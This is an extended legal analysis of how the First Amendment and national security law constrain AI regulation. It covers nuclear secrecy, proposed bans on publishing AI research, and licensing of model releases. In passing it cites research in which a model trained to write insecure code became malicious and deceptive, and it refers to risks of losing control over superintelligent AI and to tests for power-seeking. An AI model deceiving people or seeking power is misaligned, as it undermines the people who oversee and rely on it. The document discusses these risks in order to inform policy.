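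In practice, officials have relied on cooperation, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with magazines and enrichment companies. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifier for nuclear conversations as a way to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could choose to adopt it.

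The government's cooperation with an AI company can end quickly. After a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. In March, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of that technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic could keep running its existing classifier, but it would need the NNSA's help to update the list of warning signs or check the results against classified knowledge.

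Companies that cooperate more closely with the government face a legal risk. If the government gives a contractor's employees Restricted Data so that they can test a model, section 2277 applies to them, and disclosing the data can be a crime even without any link to an injury or a foreign country. The company would also find it harder to argue later that its model reached a secret independently.

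Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish guidance on when a model raises questions under the Act and to set up a clear testing process. They write that informal talks might work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will soon build equally capable models. They would prioritize open-weight models and systems that can do scientific research on their own. They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments concentrate on later steps in making a weapon. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium are the clearest example, because they work the same way whichever model a person has used.

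Zhang and Henderson also warn that the Act might override state laws on nuclear risks from AI. California's vetoed 2024 safety bill would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons that their models helped to create. They argue that federal law may already occupy this field, because the Act has no clause preserving state authority. This argument goes too far, because the Act's section on cooperation with the states, 42 U.S.C. 2021, says that it does not affect state regulation for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court also let a state jury award damages against a nuclear company for plutonium contamination, although only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. A state law that made developers pay for deaths would therefore be more likely to survive than one that restricted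 which nuclear facts a model may disclose.

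## Secrecy rules for AI research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act restricts an AI model only where the model deals with nuclear subjects. Some writers who fear advanced AI want similar secrecy for AI research itself, so that a method for training more powerful models could be secret even if a private researcher discovered it.

### The proposal

These writers argue that limits on computer chips are not enough, because developers also find better algorithms, and those that need less computing power weaken any limit on chips or large training runs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that governments may need to restrict the publication of "high-risk algorithmic secrets". They list the born-secret doctrine, the Invention Secrecy Act and prior restraint as precedents to study.

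The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. It would restrict research that brings superintelligence materially closer, including work on better training methods for general-purpose systems and more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from doing, publishing or teaching prohibited research. The paper cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent but acknowledges that the Act's application to private research is constitutionally unresolved.

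*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes how officials might enforce such a treaty. Companies and researchers doing work close to the prohibited kind would submit their results for review before publication, and automated classifiers could speed up the review.

Mark and Scher consider a version for American law, in which Congress would let agencies classify AI research done outside the government. No existing statute gives any agency that power. They support the idea as policy but expect serious trouble in court, for these reasons:

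1. The First Amendment protects research papers.
2. A classification label stops nobody from publishing until the government enforces it. The Vietnam history was already classified when the *New York Times* printed parts of it.
3. An order that enforces the label before publication is a classic prior restraint.
4. The government must therefore show, with hard evidence, that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

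The institute's page for Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the study as a starting point, not the final word.

### Papers, experiments and penalties

Research papers are an easier case for First Amendment coverage than model weights or outputs. A person writes a paper to explain an idea to other people, so a court does not have to decide whether a machine can speak or whether people can read model weights. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, wrote in July 1981 that courts had never given technical and scientific material of this kind "less than full protection". Government lawyers had argued the opposite two years earlier, in the *Progressive* appeal.

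A company's paper on a training method should have the same protection as a professor's, unless it is really an advertisement. Mark and Scher suggest that company research might receive less protection than academic work, but the weaker rules for commercial speech don't seem to fit most research. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), another opinion from the same month, explained that those rules apply mainly to speech that promotes a sale. Writers of all kinds charge for their books without losing protection.

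The government would find it easier to defend a ban on certain experiments than a ban on describing their results, because training a model is mostly conduct rather than speech.

Rules that punished people after the fact could cover far more conduct than a licensing scheme, according to the official summary of the office's other July 1981 opinion, the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*.

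Mark and Scher also overstate the authority of the test they apply. They attribute it to the Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, but it comes from Justice Stewart's concurrence, and judges have more freedom to depart from a concurrence than from a holding. Cohn, a lawyer for the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, attributed the test correctly in a court filing.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

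Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can keep privately developed ideas secret for decades. The Patent Office refers patent applications to the defence agencies that might want them kept secret. If the head of an agency thinks that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, and it cannot lift the order until the agency agrees. The number of orders reached 6,149 at the end of 1958 and stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next 20 years, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

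The committee criticized the system in 1980. It found that no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and that nobody had tested the Act under the First Amendment. Inventors could claim compensation but had filed only 29 claims since 1945, even though the main military patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders. Some orders also lasted longer than necessary. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application remained in force until February 1975.

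The Act is therefore evidence that such a system can operate, but not that it is constitutional. As the committee noted, inventors can also make their discoveries public if they give up ownership protection. An AI secrecy law would remove that choice. Under the Act, an AI researcher who posts a paper online without seeking a patent never enters the system.

One of the committee's examples does support the case for AI secrecy. A Navy patent lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's special ship paint and they would not be able to copy it within a reasonable time. The patent application was different, he said, because it was "a book which tells the complete story". An AI company can likewise let millions of people use a model without revealing how it trained the model, whereas a good research paper explains the method to the company's competitors.

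### Cryptography and the arms export rules

The dispute over public cryptography is a closer precedent, because it involved academics who wanted to publish. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might violate arms export rules. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, but withdrew it after protests.

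The export rules required a licence to share "technical data" about weapons and encryption with foreigners, even if the data was unclassified. President Carter's science adviser asked the Justice Department whether this was constitutional. In May 1978, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on cryptographic ideas, because it lacked meaningful safeguards. The office suggested that the State Department define more precisely when it would refuse a licence, and that the government take on the burden of getting a prompt court ruling whenever it blocked a communication.

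Advocates of AI secrecy could cite those remedies in reply to Mark and Scher. If better procedures could make a licensing system for cryptographic ideas constitutional, they might do the same for a review system for AI papers, without proof that each paper would cause a disaster. But the office said only that the remedies "might" overcome the difficulty, and its opinions do not bind courts.

The office returned to the rules in 1981, when the State Department proposed to revise them, and relied on *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978). In that case, an American aerospace firm had agreed to help a French company with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused export licences, but Edler sent the information anyway, and a trial court convicted the firm. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the rules too broadly. The Ninth Circuit held that the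 rules covered only data directly and significantly related to specific items on the government's list of weapons. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. Under this reading, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign company obtain arms technology.

The Justice Department distinguished a firm like Edler from a university lecturer whose audience might include foreigners, and from an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home. The government could require a licence from the firm because the firm had joined a foreign enterprise's project. The lecturer and the engineer had no such connection, and a reasonable fear that a listener might misuse the information elsewhere did not justify a prior restraint. The department made an exception for special circumstances, such as giving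 an adversary important military information for immediate use.

Applied to AI, this distinction would let the government stop an American laboratory from teaching a foreign weapons developer a new training method, but would usually protect a researcher who published the same method online. Because most AI methods also have peaceful uses, under *Edler* the government would have to prove that even the laboratory had reason to know what its customer planned.

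The Office of Legal Counsel's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) added another limit. The State Department wanted to prevent one agency from accidentally freeing another agency's information for export by releasing it. The office's lawyers replied that they did not know how the government could "recapture" information after any agency had released it, and that they could not imagine a constitutional way to restrict its export. Judge Warren had taken nearly the opposite view of the Los Alamos library reports in 1979. On the office's view, the government could do little about an AI method that was already public, however dangerous it later proved.

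### Researchers who have promised secrecy

The government has much more power over people who accept secrecy in return for access. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to submit his writings about the agency for review before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

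An AI researcher who works in a government laboratory, or who receives classified information to test a model, is in a similar position to Snepp. An independent researcher has promised the government nothing. Many company researchers sign confidentiality agreements with their employers, but those agreements protect the company's secrets, and the company can waive them if it wants to publish.

The government could try to reach more researchers by attaching conditions to grants or to the use of public computers, but such conditions also have limits. Stanford University challenged a federal contract for artificial heart research that let officials block publication of preliminary results. In 1991 a federal trial judge in Washington held that the restriction violated the First Amendment. A condition that protected secrets the government had supplied would be easier to defend.

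### Whether AI research can be defined narrowly enough

The definition of Restricted Data is broad but based on subject matter, so an expert can usually tell whether a paper concerns the design of nuclear weapons. The draft treaty's main test depends on a paper's likely effect. It restricts research on training methods if the research would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays open if it does not advance general abilities.

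Reviewers would find that test hard to apply. Scher concedes that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The drafters cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of how quickly capabilities can advance. Google researchers introduced it in a 2017 paper that mainly reported machine translation results, so a reviewer might well have approved the paper as research on a specific application.

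The draft treaty addresses this problem by letting an international body interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and change the definitions as the field develops. Researchers could then find out whether a planned paper was allowed. But each change would make the law harder to follow, and officials with wide discretion could suppress work for bad reasons. The 1978 opinion called for more precise standards for the same reason.

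A legislature could write a narrower rule by listing particular techniques, such as methods for training a large model across many small, hidden groups of chips. That would give clearer notice of what is banned, but it would not cover dangerous ideas that nobody had thought to list, and rivals could use the list to learn which techniques to look into.

### Whether the government can show the harm in advance

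Mark and Scher consider this the main obstacle. Before Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they could point to no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They also found no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

Better evidence about dangerous models would help the government, but under Stewart's test it would also have to show that harm would surely follow from publishing a particular paper. Someone would first have to read the paper, combine its method with others, obtain enough chips and train a model, and the model would then have to cause harm that nobody prevented. Most papers contribute only a little to this process, so the test would be hard to meet for any one of them, even if advocates are right that all the papers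 together are dangerous.

Mark and Scher's best reply is that proof may come too late. They note that Congress and federal agencies have often regulated only after a disaster, and argue that society might not recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than people. A judge who used Learned Hand's formula instead of Stewart's test could give that argument considerable weight. But the argument supports rules for dangerous experiments at least as well as rules against publishing papers, and limits on experiments restrict less speech.

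### Whether secrecy would work

A court would also ask whether an order could keep the method from spreading. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, have always helped keep nuclear secrets. AI research needs less equipment. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two language models, the American Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips provide. At the mid-2025 prices given in the draft treaty, eight of these chips cost about $250,000, so a university or small company in many countries could do similar work.

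Scher also admits that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. A researcher who changes jobs can remember the main idea of a training method without taking any files. If a laboratory abroad publishes the same idea, an injunction against an American author keeps the idea only from readers who have not seen the foreign paper.

Advocates reply, among other things, that delay is valuable even if secrecy eventually fails. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld a report showing that graphite would work well in nuclear reactors. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But the physicists kept that secret voluntarily, and it mattered because their rivals made a mistake. A method that dozens of laboratories are looking for is less likely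 to stay hidden. Scher expects secrecy about existing methods to delay a covert project at first, but not to provide continuing assurance that the project hasn't caught up.

Another reply is that some important methods can be shown to work only in large training runs. A small group might discover such a method but would need many more chips to confirm that it worked, and inspectors are more likely to find a larger number of chips. This argument is sound for those methods, though it relies more on controlling chips than on secrecy.

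Scher also expects a legal ban to discourage most people from doing the research. He informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if he is right, a court would have to count the lawful research that people abandoned out of caution as a harm caused by the ban.

The advocates' last reply is that the restrictions would be international, so researchers abroad would face the same ban. A treaty could not remove the First Amendment problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), Justice Hugo Black wrote for four members of the Supreme Court that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. But if a treaty led China and other leading countries to enforce the same ban, the government could argue much more plausibly in court that stopping an American paper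 would keep its method from spreading.

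## When a licence requirement is a prior restraint

A research paper is clearly speech. A rule that developers need permission to release a model is harder to classify, because governments require permission for thousands of ordinary activities. A film censor can keep an audience from seeing a film by banning it, and a building inspector can do so by rejecting the plans for a cinema with an unsafe roof, but only the censor's decision depends on what the film contains.

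Justice John Paul Stevens drew much the same contrast in his separate opinion in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), a case about licences for adult bookshops. He described neutral business permits as part of "the routine operation of a municipal government" and film licensing as "a species of content-based prior restraint". An AI licence could resemble either a neutral business permit or a film licence.

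### How closely the licence is tied to expression

The main test comes from *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988). Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, required newspapers to get an annual permit from the mayor to put coin-operated newsracks on public property. The mayor had to give a reason for refusing, but the ordinance did not limit what the reason could be. The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying, and the Supreme Court ruled in the newspaper's favour by four votes to three.

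Justice William Brennan wrote that a speaker may challenge such a law before any official has abused it, if the law has "a close enough nexus to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with expression". He was worried that newspapers had to reapply every year, which let the mayor judge them by what they had already printed, and that the ordinance applied specifically to the circulation of newspapers.

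Brennan treated building permits differently. A city might refuse one to an unpopular newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but he reasoned that building codes are too poorly suited to censorship to justify striking them down in advance. The newspaper would have to wait for a refusal and then sue.

An AI licence would have the first feature that worried Brennan. A developer that releases several models a year would have to apply each time, and officials could hold its lobbying or an earlier model's embarrassing answers against the developer. Whether the licence would have the second feature is less certain. A general-purpose model writes essays, but it also runs software and controls machines, so a judge might compare the licence to a permit for a large industrial plant.

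The test also covers conduct that people commonly use for expression, so a developer could rely on it even if a court held that a file of weights is not itself speech. In *Bernstein*, the encryption case, the appeals judges used this test to let the challenge go ahead. Justice Byron White's dissent in *Lakewood* would have ruled out that argument, because he thought the special rules for licences should apply only when the First Amendment protects the very activity that needs the licence.

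### The ban on unbridled discretion

If a licence is closely tied to expression, the law must not let officials grant or refuse it according to their own preferences, even if the procedures are fair. Birmingham's parade ordinance let officials refuse a permit if they thought public welfare, decency, good order or convenience required it. When the Supreme Court reversed Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction under the ordinance in 1969, it said that such a law needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

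*Lakewood* gives two reasons for the rule. Applicants who fear a refusal may censor themselves, and a court cannot tell an honest refusal from a disguised punishment if the law names no grounds for refusal. A government cannot cure the problem by promising to act in good faith, because the limits on its discretion must appear in the law's text, a binding interpretation or a well-established practice.

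The standards can leave officials some judgment, though. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that held rallies for legalising marijuana challenged Chicago's permit rule for park events with more than 50 people. Officials could refuse a permit on 13 grounds, including that the event would present an unreasonable danger to the health or safety of park users or the public. The Court unanimously found the grounds specific and objective enough.

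That helps supporters of an AI licence, since "unreasonable danger" is no more precise than many proposed safety standards. But park officials assess familiar dangers such as crowding, and a judge can review their decisions without much expertise. A refusal to license a model because it poses "an unacceptable risk to national security" would be much harder to review unless the agency had said in advance what it would measure and what results would be too high.

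An unpublished standard is worse than a vague one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, reported in October that the administration had not publicly released its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If companies in practice need approval under that framework, they cannot show a court that officials departed from it.

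The administration could reply that a de facto system consists only of voluntary arrangements. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers visited the distributors to ask what they had done about those titles. The Court treated this as an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. The decision would help an AI company only if it could show that officials had threatened it, expressly or by implication.

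Officials can publish the standard but keep the test questions secret, as driving examiners do. They may have good reason for the secrecy, because a developer who saw the questions could train a model to pass them.

### The safeguards for censorship

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), Brennan wrote that a person may challenge a licensing law of this kind even without having applied for a licence. He did not hold that film licensing was always unconstitutional, but he allowed it only with these safeguards:

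1. The censor has the burden of proving that the film is unprotected expression.
2. Within a specified brief period, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the showing. A statute or an authoritative court interpretation must guarantee this.
3. Any restraint before a final court ruling may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed period that sound judicial decision-making allows.
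4. The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Maryland's law had none of them. It set no deadline for the board, and after a refusal the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a judge that the film was protected. In the only reported case that stated how long this took, the first ruling took four months and the final ruling took six. The Maryland appeals court had reversed the board in every reported case, which suggests that exhibitors who could not afford to sue often gave up films they were entitled to show.

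Brennan explained that a censorship board may be less responsive than a court to free expression because its job is to censor. He pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a model. Under that procedure, a judge held a hearing one day after the parties had stated their positions and ruled within two days after the hearing ended. Brennan did not require states to adopt those time limits, and he suggested that a state could let exhibitors submit films well before the opening. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed with the result but would have abolished film censorship.

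Under the first safeguard, Maryland could ultimately ban only films that the First Amendment did not protect, such as obscene ones. If a model's release is protected speech, an AI agency that copied *Freedman*'s deadlines would still need a constitutional reason for refusing a licence. This is why Brennan refused in 1971 to apply the film cases to the Pentagon Papers.

### Which safeguards other licences need

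The Court has relaxed these requirements for licences that do not depend on content. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the city required licences for sexually oriented businesses. The police chief had 30 days to act on an application, but other departments had to inspect the premises first and had no deadline. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three justices, held that the city had to decide within a set time and allow prompt judicial review, but did not have to start the court case or carry the burden of proof. Three other justices would have required all of *Freedman*'s safeguards.

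O'Connor gave two reasons for the difference. The city was not judging the content of any book or film, and a business whose survival depends on a licence has a strong incentive to sue. An exhibitor who loses one film among many may not bother. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model also has a strong incentive to sue, but a graduate student who wants to post a modified open-weight model may, like the exhibitor, not bother.

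The Court went further in *Thomas*, holding that none of *Freedman*'s safeguards applied to a Chicago permit rule that regulated only the time, place and manner of expression. The rule still needed adequate standards and effective judicial review. Chicago had 14 days to decide on an application, could extend that by another 14, and had to explain a refusal in writing.

In *Littleton*, the Court considered how fast that review must be. The city of Littleton, Colorado, had to refuse a licence to an adult business in any of eight situations, such as an underage applicant, unpaid taxes or certain recent convictions. Officials typically had about 40 days to reach a final decision. A company called Z.J. Gifts opened a shop in the wrong zone and sued without applying for a licence. The Court held that applicants were entitled to a prompt court decision, not just prompt access to a court. But it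 found Colorado's ordinary court rules sufficient, because judges could speed up a case when delay threatened free speech.

| Requirement | Film censorship, *Freedman* | Neutral business licence, *FW/PBS* and *Littleton* | Content-neutral event permit, *Thomas* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that limit discretion | Yes, under the separate rule | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit for the official | A specified brief period | A reasonable period | No special constitutional deadline |
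| Court review | Prompt final decision, with special speed | Prompt decision, usually under ordinary rules | Effective review |
| Government must go to court and prove its case | Yes | No, according to O'Connor's opinion | No |

Justice Stephen Breyer's reasons for leniency in *Littleton* apply poorly to AI, though an AI agency would prefer the rules in that case. He stressed that the criteria were simple to apply and review. He also thought the ordinance was unlikely to keep any particular book out of the town, because other shops would qualify for licences and sell it. When an agency refuses to license a model, no other company can supply that model, and the dispute may depend on contested scientific tests. Stevens warned in the same case that the mere possibility of a prompt decision would be "emphatically insufficient" for a system that censors speech.

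### What an AI licence regulates

A licensing law has a trigger, which determines who must apply, and grounds for refusal, which determine who gets a licence. Both matter in deciding whether the law is a prior restraint. For example, a law might use a neutral trigger, requiring a licence for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but it would still work as censorship if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked the model's political answers.

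Suppose first that the law sets a computing threshold for licences and imposes neutral conditions, such as protecting the weights from theft, reporting accidents and keeping test records. The threshold applies equally to a chatbot and a weather model, and officials can check compliance without reading the model's output. *Thomas* and *Littleton* would then be the closest precedents.

A developer could object that the law singles out a few companies that supply tools for speech. In *Minneapolis Star*, the Court objected to a tax on paper and ink partly because an exemption left only a handful of the state's largest newspapers paying it. The government would answer that the largest models create special dangers, whereas Minnesota had no comparable reason for taxing large newspapers. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). It applied intermediate scrutiny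 to rules that singled out cable operators because those operators controlled what viewers could receive.

But a computing threshold is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained for a harmful purpose can be more dangerous than a large one trained to predict the weather. Legislators will therefore usually want a test for dangerous capabilities, and such tests differ in ways that matter to a court.

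An evaluator might give a model access to a simulated computer network and record whether it breaks in. The result depends on what the model does to a machine, not on anyone understanding its words. This test fits the argument that the government may regulate what code does, which courts accepted in the software cases. Another evaluator might ask the model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and have a biologist grade the answer. The model fails if its explanation is accurate and useful, so the grade depends on the answer's content.

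The government might reply that a rule is not always content-based just because officials must read a text to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the city had different rules for signs advertising something on the same site and signs advertising something elsewhere. Officials had to read a sign to classify it, but the Supreme Court held that the distinction was content-neutral on its face, because the message mattered only for determining location. It left the lower courts to decide whether the rule survived intermediate scrutiny. The biologist's test is different because the agency is worried about the substance of the answer.

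A review of a model's output in general would be the hardest kind to defend. If officials refused a licence because the output criticised the government, gave an account of an election they thought wrong or expressed opinions about religion they thought unacceptable, they would be discriminating by viewpoint, and no procedure would make that lawful. Even a rule requiring "accurate" answers would let officials decide disputed questions of fact before anyone had seen the answers.

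### Licences for advice and tools

Governments license lawyers, doctors and financial advisers, who work largely with words, so a state might try to license a chatbot as an adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after several criminal convictions, including one for taking a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC asked a court to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the First Amendment question. It held that the investment adviser statute's exemption for genuine publishers covered him because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice.

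Justice White, joined by two colleagues, would have decided the constitutional question. He thought the government may license someone who personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgement for that client. Without that personal relationship, in his view, requiring a licence to give advice restricts speech itself.

A chatbot that examines a user's tax papers and recommends a course of action looks more like White's adviser than like a newsletter. A company that publishes weights looks more like Lowe, because it has no relationship with the people who download them. But White's test is for judging whether a licence to practise a profession is legitimate. It gives little support to requiring a licence for every use of a general-purpose model, since most uses have nothing to do with professional advice.

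*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) concerned a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The company that sold it advertised that customers should follow its signals without second-guessing them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission said the company had to register as a trading adviser, and the federal appeals court for New York agreed. The court reasoned that the First Amendment did not protect the signals when they were used as the company recommended, because they then triggered action without engaging the customer's judgement.

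Mark and Scher cite the decision as evidence that courts uphold rules for software, though they wrongly describe the program as giving stock advice. The decision supports licensing an AI agent that trades or operates equipment based on its own output, but offers much weaker support for a licence covering explanations, which a user reads, questions and may ignore.

The most important recent decision on advice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to practise conversion therapy on minors, and defined the therapy to include any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talked with her clients, asked a federal court to block the law as it applied to her. The lower courts refused because they thought the law regulated professional conduct and affected her speech only incidentally.

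On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it a "treatment". The law let Chiles support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one, so it discriminated by viewpoint. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test, and it did not change how the law applies to physical treatments.

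Gorsuch said the test is whether a law "regulates speech in the case at hand", even if it mostly regulates conduct. An agency could not avoid scrutiny by calling a review of a model's answers a "capability evaluation" or a "safety test". Gorsuch also described *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the case on training terrorist groups, as a strict scrutiny case, which strengthens the demanding reading of *Holder*.

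The ruling does not protect everything a model might write. It kept the exceptions for speech closely connected to separate unlawful conduct and for laws that restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. Colorado's law was especially objectionable because it favoured one opinion over another, which a rule against explaining how to build a weapon does not do. Such a rule would still be content-based, so the government would ordinarily have to satisfy strict scrutiny unless an exception applied.

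Chiles, a therapist, held a state licence and did not challenge the requirement to have one. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with professionals' qualifications without dictating a point of view. By analogy, a rule that a developer must have adequate security and trained safety staff should be easier to defend than a rule about which answers its model may give. The analogy is limited because patients choose a therapist for her skill, whereas a developer's good qualifications don't show that its latest model is safe.

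*Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, an April 2026 Bloomberg Government opinion article, predicts many challenges to limits on what professionals may say to clients. If courts strike down some of those limits, AI companies will cite those rulings, and states will find it harder to defend an AI licence by comparing it to the licensing of doctors.

### National security rules that burden expression

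The government's best modern precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had effectively banned TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law restricted their speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the government had a reason unrelated to the content of any video, which was to prevent China from using the app to collect personal data about Americans.

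The Court gave substantial respect to Congress's predictions about national security, even though it accepted that the app had not yet handed over data in the way Congress feared. That deference would matter more for an AI licence than anything in the film or bookshop cases, because the strongest arguments for licensing also rest on predictions.

The TikTok precedent applies best to dangers that do not depend on anyone reading a model's output, such as a foreign government stealing the weights or an agent attacking a power station. It applies poorly to written instructions, because the government objects to the knowledge they give the reader. The TikTok law also left Americans free to post the same videos elsewhere, while a model denied a licence might have no close substitute. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that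 the law was content-neutral.

### Mark and Scher's case for model approval

Mark and Scher think that a model approval rule would probably survive. They reason that:

1. A rule requiring permission to release a model, or to offer it through an API, is an administrative prior restraint.
2. Such a restraint is lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, available judicial review and a burden on the government to justify refusal.
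3. Approval regulation can supply all four.
4. Safety tests aim at dangerous conduct such as power-seeking, so a court could treat them as content-neutral, in which case the procedural safeguards would be unnecessary.

The first two steps follow the film and bookshop cases fairly closely. The last step overstates *Thomas*, because even a neutral permit rule needs standards and effective review.

The third step has a more serious problem. Mark and Scher model AI approval on the agencies that certify aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. There, the company must show that its product is safe, and the agency can refuse if the evidence is inadequate. *Freedman* puts the burden on the censor, who must prove that the speech is unprotected. A scheme can't put the burden on both sides, so the legislature would have to give up either the usual rule that the company proves safety or the safeguard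 that a court is most likely to demand if it thinks the licence controls content.

Speed is another difficulty. The study warns that agencies' procedures may be too slow for AI, and slow procedures also delay applicants.

Mark and Scher raise the main objection to their own fourth step. Current language models produce almost nothing but text, which a person reads or other software acts on, so a safety test may directly restrict speech. They add that training a model to pass a safety test might also change the political opinions it expresses or its willingness to discuss lawful topics. Similarly, when researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it sometimes became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects.

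The objection based on the side effect is weaker. The experiment shows that training can have surprising results, but not that safety training suppresses any particular view. A judge would probably treat an unintended change as an incidental burden, unless officials knew about it and used the test to cause it.

The point about text is stronger, and Mark and Scher don't fully answer it. They contrast safety tests with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, and compare a ban on bioweapon instructions to a ban on conduct. The purposes are different, but a good purpose does not make a rule neutral if the rule identifies forbidden text by its subject. *Chiles*, which the Court decided six months after they wrote, also makes the label "conduct" less useful.

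They prepare for that result by arguing that a content-based approval rule could survive strict scrutiny. They rely on *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Court let Florida bar judicial candidates from personally asking donors for money and said that a law need not be "perfectly tailored". They suggest that regulators borrow risk categories from the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also read *Holder* as allowing the government to act on future harms, but expect the case to help more with biological weapons than with a loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

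A court could plausibly uphold a narrow rule. It could accept that the government has a compelling interest in preventing biological attacks, that an expert panel can identify answers that would give an attacker real help, and that no milder measure would work once a developer has published the weights. It would be less likely to accept refusing a licence for a model that stays on a company's servers, where milder measures are available.

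In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. This casts doubt on Mark and Scher's prediction that approval regulation will probably survive if its procedures are good, though it need not contradict their advice that legislators assume a high level of First Amendment protection when they draft the law.

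### Safeguards before the courts decide

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

This is sensible because wrongly omitting the safeguards would do more harm than adding them needlessly. Without them, a judge who held that weights are speech might block the whole system just when officials are trying to stop a dangerous release. If Congress adds them and courts later hold that weights are not speech, the agency will have worked under deadlines it could have avoided. Clear standards and quick appeals would also protect developers from favouritism, whatever the First Amendment requires.

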